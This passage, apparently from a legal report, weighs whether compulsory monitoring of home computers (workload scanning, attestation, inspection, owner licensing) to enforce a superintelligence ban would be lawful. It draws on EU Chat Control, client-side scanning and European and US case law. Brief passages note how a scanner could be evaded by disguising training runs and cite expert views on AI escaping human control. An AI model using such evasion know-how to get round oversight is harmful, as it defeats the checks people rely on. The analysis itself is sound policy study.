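The 2020 ruling also limits automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data, allowing it only during a serious threat to national security. Mildebrath and González Vidal list the safeguards: the analysis must be temporary, the authorities must publish general information about it, and the decision to use it must be open to effective review. The authorities must set specific, reliable and non-discriminatory criteria in advance and re-examine them regularly. A person must check every positive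 result. These rules apply to analysis of records about communications, so the Court could hardly be more lenient with software that examines the files and messages themselves.

They would also make a scanner easier to evade. Someone training a forbidden system would try to disguise it as a game or a film render, and a scanner that could not learn would miss new disguises unless officials kept rewriting its criteria. Publishing those criteria in enough detail for owners to challenge them would also help people evade the scanner.

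It is less certain whether scanning would violate the essence of privacy. *Schrems I* concerned authorities with general access to content, whereas under workload scanning the agency would receive only reports. The agency's lawyers could compare this with the Portuguese emails case, where officials could not read everything and could use what they read for only one purpose. Computer owners would reply that the software acts for the state and reads everything. The Council's own lawyers raised a similar concern in 2023 about a proposed regulation on child-abuse material. The judges might avoid the question by finding that scanning every home computer fails the strict necessity test, which seems the most likely outcome for any permanent programme.

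### Searching phones and computers

In February 2021, Austrian customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel. Police seized the addressee's phone and tried twice to unlock it without asking a prosecutor or judge. In *Landeck* (2024), the Court of Justice held that police need prior approval from a court or an independent body to access data on a phone, except in properly justified urgent cases (summarised in VBB's *AG Opinion in Imagens Medicas*, 2025). The Court treated even the failed attempts as an intrusion covered by EU data-protection law. It required the reviewer to weigh the seriousness of the offence against the intrusion, but did not limit phone searches to serious crimes.

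Lawyers in the Portuguese case debated whether *Landeck* also covered work emails. According to VBB's *Dawn raids* (2025), the Advocate General thought it did not, because competition officials investigate businesses and a personal phone holds far more about an individual in one place. In July 2026 the Court agreed about business emails, but added that officials need prior approval from a court or independent body to obtain data from phones or computers that people also use privately. In *CJEU confirms competition authorities’ information-gathering powers*, Macfarlanes notes that this requirement appears in the reasoning, not in the binding part of the ruling, but expects later judges to follow it.

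Compulsory inspection of home computers would need the same approval if officials wanted to read files. A judge would have little to assess, because the programme by definition involves no suspicion of the owner. The Court of Justice took a similar view of fingerprinting in March 2026, in a case about a French demonstrator who had refused to give his fingerprints. According to Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 151*, the Court held that police may not systematically collect suspects' fingerprints and photographs without assessing strict necessity in each case. A state may punish someone for refusing only if the collection was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate. EU law gives biometric data extra protection, so the ruling does not directly govern computers. But the demonstrator was a suspect, and it would be odd to require an individual reason for photographing him but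 not for searching the computer of someone who is not under suspicion.

Most of this case law on personal data would not apply to a visit that checked only the chips and firmware, though the inspector would still be entering a home. Such a visit would have a reasonable chance of passing the proportionality test if an attestation report had shown that a limit was disabled and a judge had approved the visit. Without such a report, officials would have to explain why attestation could not establish the same facts as a visit.

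Owner licensing is the easiest of the four measures to defend. A register of people who hold large numbers of AI chips contains mainly civil identity data, which the Court considers less sensitive, and it covers only those who choose to acquire unusual equipment. EU firearms law already requires every member state to register guns and their owners, and to keep the records for 30 years after a weapon is destroyed. But the chip register should not be public. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the Court struck down an EU rule that gave everyone access to information about companies' owners, although it did not object to the registers themselves.

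The Portuguese ruling would also help the agency inspect companies that hold licences. Officials could examine relevant business records without a judge's prior approval if the law limited their powers and allowed a full review afterwards. Schoenherr, an Austrian law firm, reads the ruling as covering company devices whose private use the employer has banned. A licence holder who ran the chips from a family computer would fall under the stricter rule, so the agency would do better to inspect the chips and not the computer's files.

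## What happened to earlier laws that put monitoring on personal devices

European courts have ruled on stored phone records and weakened encryption, but not on a law requiring software on everyone's device to inspect what the owner is doing. Several governments have tried to introduce such laws, but politicians dropped or stalled the most ambitious ones before any judge considered them. These attempts are therefore better evidence of the objections a monitoring law would meet than of whether it would be legal.

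### The EU's 2022 proposal on private messages

On 11 May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation to find child sexual abuse material online. Critics call it "Chat Control". Companies would have to assess the risk that abusers were using their services and take steps to reduce it. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a *detection order*. The order would make a company search the messages of everyone who used the service, or everyone who used the risky part of it.

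An order could cover images that investigators had already confirmed as abuse, new images, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Orders could last up to 24 months for images and 12 months for grooming. A new EU agency would supply the indicators to search for, but each company would choose its own software.

The Commission did not exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. According to the Council Legal Service's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2023), a company that carries them would have to abandon effective encryption, build a back door into it, or check each message on the user's device before encrypting it. The third method is called *client-side scanning*.

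### How client-side scanning works, and how its target could change

A client-side scanner finds known abusive images by comparing each picture's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints, as online platforms already do on their own servers. The fingerprint stays almost the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture. No such list can exist for new images or grooming, so the scanner needs a classifier, a program trained on examples that estimates how likely something is to be abusive.

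The main technical objection is that the matching software works the same way whatever the list contains. Someone who controlled the list could add the fingerprint of a political cartoon or a leaked document, and every phone would scan for it. Owners would have trouble noticing, because they cannot turn a fingerprint back into a picture. A classifier can be given a new target just as easily, through a software update. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026), a group of cryptography and security researchers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

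In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs as they were uploaded to its cloud storage, although no law required this. It promised to check them only against fingerprints supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two jurisdictions, so that no single government could add its own. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program and produced unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 without any court having ruled on it. The company later said that scanning for one kind of content would open the way to bulk surveillance.

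Supporters reply that the danger is manageable. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles fingerprints of abuse images, says the technology for matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. Under the Commission's proposal, the new EU agency would prepare and review the indicators, and a court or independent body would have to approve each order. The software could not extract anything beyond what it needed to detect abuse.

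These safeguards would make it harder to change the target secretly, but a later legislature could amend them. Amending a rule about an existing scanner would be much easier than persuading the public to accept a new scanner.

The objection is stronger against workload scanning. Nobody could list the fingerprints of every forbidden training run, so the scanner would need a classifier, and the agency would have to update it whenever people found new ways to train AI. An owner could hardly tell whether an update was meant to detect a new training method or something else.

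### The Council lawyers' opinion

The Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws, asked its lawyers whether detection orders for private messages complied with the Charter. Their opinion of 26 April 2023, which later leaked, found a "serious risk" that the orders would be too unclear, violate the essence of the right to privacy, and be disproportionate.

The Council Legal Service objected that the proposal did not describe the scanning technology in enough detail or state an acceptable error rate. The proposal also set no meaningful threshold for how much risk would justify an order. Companies and officials would therefore decide later how far the law intruded on people's rights, although the Charter requires the law itself to define this.

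The lawyers based their concern about the essence of privacy on *Schrems I*, the 2015 ruling on general access to the content of communications. The Commission had specified that scanners must extract only what they needed to detect abuse. The lawyers answered that a scanner would still have to analyse every user's messages to find the few involving abuse. They also considered that the right to data protection was affected in the same way whether or not officials ever saw the results. A government could expect the same answer if it defended workload scanning by arguing that the agency received only reports.

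The lawyers thought the Court of Justice was unlikely to accept the scanning as proportionate. They reasoned from the national-security exception in the Court's 2020 ruling, which concerned traffic and location data. Messages are more sensitive than such data, and child abuse, however serious, is not a threat to national security.

The lawyers also rejected the idea that an order was targeted because it named a particular service. Such an order would still cover everyone who used the service, whether or not anything connected them with abuse. Abusers would probably move to services without an order, so authorities would have to keep adding services until they were permanently monitoring nearly all private communication. The lawyers advised that if the Council wanted to keep private messages in the law, orders should cover people only where there were reasonable grounds to connect them with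 abuse.

#### The Commission's reply

Three weeks later, European Commission officials answered in *Balancing the rights of children with users' rights* (2023), a discussion paper that did not set out an official position. They noted that the Court had never ruled on a measure of this kind, so the outcome was uncertain. The data-retention rulings concerned storing everyone's records under a general law, whereas a court would issue each detection order for a limited period, after examining a specific service, and only if other measures had not reduced the risk enough. Governments also have a duty to protect children from abuse, which violates their rights.

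The European Commission paper also argued that this offence differs from most others because "the content is the crime". Police can investigate a burglary without reading messages, but abusers share images in private conversations, and investigators may have no other way to find the images. Someone defending workload scanning could make a similar argument, since forbidden training happens inside the computer. But a confirmed abuse image is illegal wherever it turns up, while the same calculations might be lawful or forbidden depending on the scale of the run or whether the owner has approval.

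Academic reviewers took a view closer to that of the Council's lawyers. *Fundamental rights assessment of the framework for detection orders* concluded from the Court's case law that indiscriminate analysis of confidential communications affects the essence of the rights involved. Agence Europe's *Despite doubts of Legal Service of EU Council, member states maintain objectives* reported that a large group of national governments still wanted detection orders for private messages, and that an equally large group wanted a better balance with privacy.

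The opinion is legal advice, and the Court might disagree with it. The Court relaxed its rules on IP addresses in 2024, but that ruling has little bearing on scanning the content of messages. The opinion is a bigger problem for workload scanning than for the proposal it addressed. The Commission could at least point out that a court would assess each messaging service separately, a safeguard that would be missing from a law that put a scanner on every home computer.

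### The retreat from mandatory scanning

In November 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from detection orders. Governments took longer to agree. Countries chairing the Council first proposed limiting the orders to high-risk services, then having devices scan messages before encryption only if the user consented, but neither proposal won enough support. On 30 October 2025, Denmark, then chairing the Council, proposed removing mandatory detection orders altogether. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, Denmark cited persistent concerns about fundamental rights, cybersecurity and the reliability of the technology.

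Denmark instead proposed making permanent the temporary exemption that lets companies scan messages voluntarily. Companies need the exemption because EU rules on the confidentiality of communications have covered webmail and messaging apps since December 2020. The EU adopted the exemption in 2021 and extended it in 2024. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo use it.

In March 2026, Parliament refused to extend the exemption without restrictions, and it expired on 3 April. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that the head of the EU's police agency expressed grave concern, because investigators rely on what companies find. According to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, the Commission said that reports of newly created abuse material had risen more than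 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI, and reports of grooming had risen twelvefold.

Governments then put forward a replacement. On 9 July, more members of Parliament voted to reject it than to keep it, but rejection at that stage required an absolute majority of 361 (KultureGeek, *Chat Control est de retour pour scanner vos messages privés en Europe*, 2026). Parliament amended the text, and the Council accepted the amended version later that month. The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028.

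Under the amended text in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), the exemption does not cover messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" protect a message on the sender's device before it is encrypted. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* notes that this rules out client-side scanning, which the earlier exemption had permitted. A person must also confirm any newly discovered material before the company reports it, and companies must publish their scanners' error rates.

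#### Whether voluntary scanning avoids the legal problem

Voluntary scanning usually falls outside the Fourth Amendment, but the Charter is harder to avoid. According to the European Parliament text, such scanning interferes with the privacy of all users and must therefore meet the Charter's conditions. The law firm Wiggin reports that in January 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor considered general automated analysis of all text messages neither necessary nor proportionate. A legislature could therefore expect a Charter challenge even if it allowed, but did not require, computer makers to scan for AI training.

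#### Negotiations in late 2026

Parliament, the Council and the Commission were still negotiating the permanent law in early December 2026. By June they had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of it. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reported that they still disagreed about whether companies could choose to scan all their users or would have to scan only suspects. A sixth round of talks on 29 September ended without agreement on private chats, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026).

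A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November describes the deadlock. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament's negotiators would accept only searches for known material, aimed at particular users and approved in advance by a judge. Parliament's position is close to what the Council's own lawyers recommended in 2023. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Green group, told Rudl (*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026) that any text permitting mass surveillance would be unlawful and not survive in court.

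In a paper dated 27 November, Ireland, now chairing the Council, offered to make voluntary scanning permanent if governments accepted detection orders aimed at individual users or specific parts of a service (Heise online, *Chat scanning*). The German Bar Association objected that the paper also removes the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scanning rules, which could allow client-side scanning again. In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, the campaigner and former MEP Breyer (2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

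Governments' ambassadors discussed the offer on 2 December, and negotiators planned to finish on 8 December. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, described this as far from certain. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption will continue until April 2028.

### Britain's unused scanning power

Section 121 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a company to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse content, including in private messages. The Act does not mention client-side scanning, but a company that kept end-to-end encryption would have few other ways to comply with such an order. WhatsApp and Signal said they would stop serving British users rather than weaken their encryption.

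In 2022, the barrister Matthew Ryder advised the campaign group Index on Censorship that the draft law would allow Ofcom to impose mass surveillance of private messages without independent approval, and that this would probably breach the rights to privacy and free expression. *Podchasov*, the Strasbourg ruling against weakening encryption for everyone, has since strengthened his case.

In September 2023, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would use the power only where it was technically feasible and the technology was accurate enough, but Parliament kept the power in the Act. Ofcom consulted on accuracy standards from December 2024 to March 2025. It had issued no order by the end of 2025, so judges had no particular scanner to assess.

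### India's compulsory phone app

On 28 November 2025, India's telecommunications department privately ordered phone makers to install a government app, Sanchar Saathi, on all new phones within 90 days. Makers also had to use software updates to add it to phones already in the supply chain. People can use the app to block a stolen phone, report fraud, and check whether a handset is genuine by its identity number. The order required makers to ensure that users could see the app when they first set up a phone, and barred makers from disabling its functions.

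Opposition politicians and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, objected that the state was putting software on everyone's phone without consent. They relied on *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), in which India's Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy and required any intrusion on it to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Reuters reported that Apple did not intend to comply.

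The government withdrew the requirement on 3 December, two days after the order became public. It said compulsion was unnecessary because so many people were downloading the app voluntarily. No court had ruled on the order, and the government did not concede that it was unlawful.

### American bills on 3D printers

Legislators in several American states want to require 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. In January 2026, New York's governor included such a requirement in her budget proposals, and lawmakers in Washington State introduced a similar bill. California's AB 2047 followed in February. Later versions may differ, but as introduced, the bill would require printer makers to certify that their models contained approved blocking technology, and would ban the sale of other models.

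A printer designed to block gun parts would compare each design with known gun parts, or look for similar shapes, before printing it. It would make mistakes because many gun parts resemble ordinary brackets and tubes, and a determined user could evade the check by altering a design or splitting it into pieces. EFF also warns that the same technology could be used to block other designs, such as copies of patented spare parts, which is the same objection raised against client-side scanning.

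Opponents can argue that design files are speech protected by the First Amendment, and that some people have a Second Amendment right to make guns at home. The Fourth Amendment argument depends on whether the printer reports what it finds. A printer that refused a job without reporting it would reveal nothing to officials, so the check would be hard to describe as a government search. If the printer had to send every design to a remote server for checking, its owner would have a much stronger case.

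### California's age signals

California's AB 1043, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, comes closer to requiring ordinary computers to report facts about their users. It requires operating system companies to ask for the user's age or date of birth during account setup. The operating system must then tell apps which of four age brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Companies don't have to check the answer against an identity document. The state can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

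The Act sets a start date of 1 January 2027. Google and Meta supported it, while film and streaming companies worried about accounts that several family members share. Free-software developers objected that an operating system written by volunteers may have no accounts and no central company to carry out the checks.

In December 2025, a federal judge blocked a Texas law before it took effect. The law would have required app stores to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before a child downloaded an app. The judge held that it probably violated the First Amendment because it restricted access to lawful speech. The order was preliminary, and Texas could appeal. The ruling would be less useful for challenging AB 1043, which does not require anyone to prove their age or get a parent's permission. The ruling also did not decide whether sending an age signal is a search.

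### Comparing the attempts with attestation and scanning

The EU gave up mandatory scanning and India gave up its compulsory app for political reasons, so neither decision is a legal precedent. The EU's retreat is stronger evidence of a legal weakness than India's, because EU governments debated detailed legal advice for more than two years. India's government changed course within days, in response to public anger and resistance from manufacturers. Britain's scanning power is still law, but nobody has been ordered to scan anything, so its survival is little evidence that it is lawful.

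| Measure | What the device or service does | Who receives the information | Closest test measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU detection orders | Examines messages and images | The company, then an EU agency and the police | Workload scanning |
| UK section 121 | Examines messages and images | The company, then the police | Workload scanning |
| 3D-printer bills | Examines designs and blocks gun parts | Possibly nobody | Workload scanning, but without a report |
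| Sanchar Saathi order | Carries a government app | The telecommunications department, when the app sends it data | Partly status attestation |
| California's AB 1043 | Sends apps an age bracket | App developers | Status attestation |

AB 1043 most closely resembles status attestation, since it requires every operating system to transmit one small fact and no content. It would still be only a limited precedent, because the user supplies the age, the signal goes to private developers, and the state does not compile a register. Under attestation, a device would report to an agency that could penalise its owner, which makes the Fourth Amendment and Charter questions difficult.

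Sanchar Saathi resembles attestation in that the government wanted software on every phone and had an interest in confirming each handset's identity. But an app can request access to a phone's camera, messages and call records, and an update can add new functions. An attestation chip that could respond to only one fixed query would avoid that danger, though people might still object to a compulsory device that sends information to the state.

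The printer bills also resemble the built-in compute limit that attestation would check. A chip that blocked forbidden training without reporting anything would raise fewer privacy problems than any of the scanning laws.

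## Arguing that the danger justifies the intrusion

Defenders of a ban would say that it justifies the loss of privacy because nothing a government learned from a home computer could matter as much as human extinction. Judges would take this argument seriously, since nearly every test they apply takes account of the danger. But they rarely decide a case on the size of a feared harm alone.

### The expected-loss argument

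The argument relies on *expected loss*, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is about 800 million lives, not counting people who would have been born later. Scher and colleagues call such a risk unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

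Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a related comparison with the first atomic test in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Before the test in 1945, some of the scientists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that leading AI scientists now offer the opposite of reassurance, because they know of no way to control a system more intelligent than people.

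The case for monitoring homes can count only part of the total risk, because a ban would deal with data centres by other means. Let *q* be the chance that, despite those other controls, someone would use home computers to build a system that kills everyone, and let *r* be the share of that risk that monitoring would remove. With *N* people alive, monitoring would save *N* × *q* × *r* lives on average. If *N* is 8 billion, *q* is one in 10,000 and *r* is one in ten, that is 80,000 lives, about twice the number of people who die on American roads each year.

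The argument therefore holds even under quite cautious assumptions. Its defenders can add that a court could later reverse a decision that wrongly allowed monitoring, whereas extinction would be permanent. The monitoring would also protect computer owners' own lives, so the intrusion would not be solely for other people's benefit.

However, nobody can measure *q*. If it is one in ten million, the same calculation gives 80 lives saved. The calculation also favours the most intrusive measure. If workload scanning removed twice as much of the risk as status attestation, it would save another 80,000 lives on the first assumption, and inspecting every home might save more. A judge who relied on the calculation alone would have no reason to stop at any of the four measures.

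Monitoring could also cause harm beyond the loss of privacy. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarian rule, although they think the present course is worse. A permanent system for examining every computer would increase that risk, and tyranny might also be hard to reverse.

American judges once applied a similar formula to free speech. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Four justices asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction. Under this test, a revolution would be so grave that even a remote chance of one was enough. The Court effectively abandoned this approach in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which protects advocacy of crime unless the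 speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

Courts now usually ask what evidence supports the predicted danger and how the measure would reduce it. They may also ask whether a less intrusive measure would work and when the monitoring would end. How strictly they ask varies widely between cases.

### American cases that trusted the government's prediction

In February 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to be vaccinated against smallpox. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him five dollars. He had offered to prove that vaccination was dangerous, but the trial judge would not hear his evidence. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Jacobson v. Commonwealth of Massachusetts* (1905) that a legislature may choose between competing medical theories. He added that courts should intervene only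 if a safety law has "no real or substantial relation" to its purpose or plainly violates a constitutional right.

A government could use *Jacobson* to argue that elected officials, not judges, should choose between experts who disagree about AI. But in that case smallpox was already spreading in Cambridge, and most doctors had believed in vaccination for nearly a century. Harlan also said that courts could stop a measure that went far beyond what public safety required. The case involved no search, and it came long before the modern tests for restricting fundamental rights.

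The Court has since accepted predictions supported by less direct evidence. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support" to foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010, text on Justia), activists wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The Court held, 6–3, that Congress could forbid even this teaching, because the group might use the lessons to buy time before new attacks. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that in national security, conclusions must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence".

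Any government brief defending computer monitoring would quote that sentence. But Roberts also emphasised that Congress had restricted only support coordinated with a limited number of designated foreign groups, each of which could challenge its designation in court. He declined to say that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organisations. The groups were also undoubtedly violent, so the Court had to predict only how they would use the help. To uphold the monitoring of home computers, it would have to accept predictions about both the danger itself and who would cause it.

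The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the most recent of these cases. Congress had passed a law banning TikTok, a video app with 170 million American users, unless it was separated from its Chinese owner. The company objected that China was unlikely to use the app to spy on Americans. The Court upheld the law without dissent. The justices thought it reasonable to infer that China might obtain users' data through TikTok, even if it had not yet done so, because the record showed that China had spent years collecting data on Americans. They also held that Congress did not have to choose the option that restricted speech least.

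The ABA Journal points out that the Court linked its deference in the TikTok case to national security and foreign policy. A treaty on superintelligence would involve both, but the ruling otherwise gives less support to compulsory monitoring. The TikTok law was meant to keep a foreign government from collecting Americans' data, whereas a monitoring law would have their own government collect it. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow. In a separate opinion, Neil Gorsuch noted that officials had studied the problem for years and negotiated over alternatives before Congress acted.

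None of these three cases involved the Fourth Amendment. In *Chandler*, the Georgia drug-testing case, the Court did review searches without suspicion, and it refused to accept a hypothetical danger as justification. Deference would therefore help a government show that preventing an AI catastrophe is an important purpose, but it might not be enough to make searching everyone reasonable.

### When a real emergency was not enough

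In late 2020, New York limited religious services to 10 people in areas with the most Covid-19 infections and to 25 in the areas around them. Shops that the state classed as essential had no limit. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the Supreme Court blocked the limits on services, 5–4. The disease had already killed more than 250,000 Americans, and the majority accepted that slowing it was a compelling aim, but held that the Constitution still applied in a pandemic. It found no evidence that the churches and synagogues in the case had spread the disease, and said the state could have set milder limits, such as one based on the size of the building.

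Gorsuch added that *Jacobson* gave governments much less power than they supposed, because Jacobson could have avoided vaccination by paying a small fine. A computer owner could likewise argue that the case doesn't support a law that offers no alternative to being monitored.

The ruling has an important limit as a precedent because New York had restricted worship more tightly than shopping, while a law covering every computer would not single out a religion. *Cuomo* is more useful for showing that judges may examine milder alternatives even when the danger is certain and already killing people.

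American judges also have reason to be wary of deference. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that Japanese Americans on the West Coast were a security threat. Forty years later, a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld evidence contradicting that claim. The Supreme Court disowned the ruling in 2018.

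### Compulsory vaccination in Strasbourg

Europe's closest equivalent to *Jacobson* is the European Court of Human Rights' *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic*. Czech law requires parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. Officials can fine parents who refuse without good reason, and nursery schools can turn their children away, but nobody can vaccinate a child by force. The court upheld the law by sixteen votes to one, according to its press release *Court's first judgment on compulsory childhood vaccination* (2021).

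The European Court of Human Rights considered vaccination an intimate matter but gave this less weight because Czech law did not allow anyone to be vaccinated by force. It relied on the firm view of Czech medical authorities that ending compulsory vaccination would endanger public health. It also referred to *social solidarity*, the idea that most people can be asked to accept a very small risk to protect those who cannot be vaccinated.

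The best European argument for status attestation is probably that each owner would accept a small intrusion to protect everyone from a much greater danger. The penalty for refusing could also be modest.

However, measles stops spreading only when nearly everyone is vaccinated. Germany told the court that this requires 95 per cent coverage, and that voluntary vaccination there had never exceeded 93 per cent. Each vaccinated child is one fewer who can infect others. A report from a law-abiding computer owner protects nobody in that way and only lets the agency rule that owner out. The agency could answer that if some computers did not have to report, anyone planning forbidden training would use one of those. That is a real reason for wide coverage, but it means checking innocent people to find guilty ones, which European judges treat with much more suspicion than public-health measures.

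The scientific evidence for vaccination was also much stronger than any evidence of danger from home computers. Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog about the court, explains that the judges relied on agreement among scientists and governments that vaccines are necessary, effective and safe. Governments disagreed about whether to make vaccination compulsory, which gave the Czech authorities more latitude. A government monitoring computers could point to similar disagreement about methods.

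### Germany's demand for a concrete danger

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has most directly addressed the claim that a general threat justifies searching everyone's data. It reviews German laws under the country's constitution, the Basic Law, in addition to the European rules.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police used *Rasterfahndung*, or dragnet searching, to look for undiscovered terrorists. They collected records from universities, residents' registration offices and the central register of foreigners, and searched them by computer for people who matched a profile. The profile included men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students, were Muslim, and came from certain countries. In the state of North Rhine-Westphalia alone, police received records on about 5.2 million people. As far as the court could tell, the searches across Germany exposed no hidden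 terrorists.

A Moroccan student complained, and the court ruled for him in April 2006. It held that police may carry out a dragnet search only if there is a *concrete danger* to something as important as a person's life or the security of the state, meaning that specific facts make harm sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future. A general threat of terrorism, which had existed continuously since 2001, was not enough without further facts, such as signs that someone was preparing an attack.

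As with the EU's national-security exception, a forecast about home computers would probably not be enough to justify monitoring them. Evidence that a group in Hamburg was buying gaming cards for a forbidden training run might justify a search for that group's computers, perhaps including a search of records about many innocent buyers, but not making everyone report permanently.

#### The right to a computer that nobody has tampered with

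In February 2008, the court ruled on another North Rhine-Westphalia law, which let the state's intelligence agency secretly hack into computers. It found that existing protections for homes, communications and personal data left a gap, because someone who enters a computer can learn much about its owner's life at once. It therefore recognised a right to the *confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems*, which it derived from the Basic Law's protection of personality and human dignity.

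The right protects both the confidentiality of the data in a system and the integrity of the system itself. Because it protects integrity, the state can violate it by gaining control of a computer's functions or storage, even before reading anything. It covers devices that can hold enough personal information to give a meaningful picture of someone's life, which includes ordinary computers and phones but not a simple heating control.

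The state may secretly enter such a system only if facts point to a concrete danger to an interest of paramount importance, and normally only with a judge's approval. The court counts among these interests life, liberty, and public goods whose loss would threaten the foundations of the state or of human existence, so preventing extinction qualifies. Officials need not show that the harm will happen soon if particular facts already point to a danger from particular people. But the court did not allow the size of a possible harm to replace those facts.

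Workload scanning and remote inspection would clearly restrict this right, because both would give the state's software access to everything on the machine. It is less clear that status attestation would, because a sealed chip that the agency could not reprogram would give it no control over the computer and no access to its contents. Owners would also know about the chip, whereas the 2008 ruling concerned secret access.

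#### The 2025 rulings on state spyware

The court applied these principles again in two decisions from June 2025, published that August. Both concerned spyware that police secretly install on a suspect's device to read messages before encryption or after decryption. In *Trojaner I*, the court upheld North Rhine-Westphalia's use of such software to prevent terrorist offences. In *Trojaner II*, it held that police investigating past crimes may not use the software for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. It also found a formal defect in the law on searching a suspect's whole device, but left that law in force until the legislature corrected it.

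A government could cite *Trojaner I* to show that German law allows a severe intrusion when the danger is serious enough. The case would be much less useful for defending universal scanning, because the powers it concerned were directed at preventing particular offences. *Trojaner II* suggests that exceeding a compute limit could not justify spyware if the law treated exceeding the limit as a minor offence. A legislature could raise the maximum sentence, but the police would still need a reason to choose a particular person's computer.

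### Suspending Article 8 in an emergency

The European Convention allows a government to suspend some rights openly instead of arguing that it has respected them. Article 15 permits this *derogation* "in time of war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The government must tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what it has done and why, and when the measures end. It can suspend the right to privacy under Article 8 only as far as the emergency strictly requires. It cannot suspend the bans on torture and slavery, or the rule against punishing people for acts that were lawful at the time. It also cannot suspend the right to life, except for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war.

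The European Court of Human Rights looks for a crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. The crisis must be actual or imminent, and ordinary powers must be plainly inadequate.

The main modern test is *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009). After September 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty to detain without trial foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport. No other Convention state derogated over the threat from al-Qaeda. In 2004, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted by eight votes to one that there was an emergency but ruled against the detention powers. Lord Hoffmann, the one judge who disagreed that there was an emergency, argued that terrorist attacks could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation.

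The Grand Chamber in Strasbourg also accepted that there was an emergency and said that a government need not wait for disaster before acting. But it held that the detention powers were disproportionate because they applied only to foreigners, although British citizens also posed a threat. A monitoring law could fail for a similar reason if it covered households but exempted companies or public laboratories that could do the same training.

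The ruling also helps a government that relies on a long-running emergency. The court said its case law had never expressly required an emergency to be temporary, and noted that the one in Northern Ireland had lasted many years. However, the length of an emergency could still affect whether the measures were proportionate.

A superintelligence ban would test the limits of that reasoning, because a derogation might have to last for decades. Eventually, monitoring would become the ordinary way of governing computers, and a claim that it was exceptional would be hard to believe. A government would have a much stronger case for derogating for a few months if, for example, a dangerous training method were stolen and officials needed time to work out which machines could use it.

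Derogation would also leave in place the limits in the EU Charter and the Fourth Amendment, neither of which has an equivalent clause. The Charter does have the narrow exception for storing data during a serious national-security threat. In an American court, a government would have to rely on arguments such as O'Connor's remark about roadblocks to stop imminent attacks.

### The evidence available in late 2026

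A legislature seeking to justify monitoring could begin with expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues also report that some independent experts' median estimates for when AI will automate its own research range from 2028 to 2033. Judges would treat such figures as informed opinion, because nobody can test them against past cases.

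The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, would carry more weight because governments supported it and it reviewed the research on both sides. Both sides in a court case would quote it, because it found that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently but were improving at relevant tasks such as working autonomously. Experts still disagreed about how likely such an escape was.

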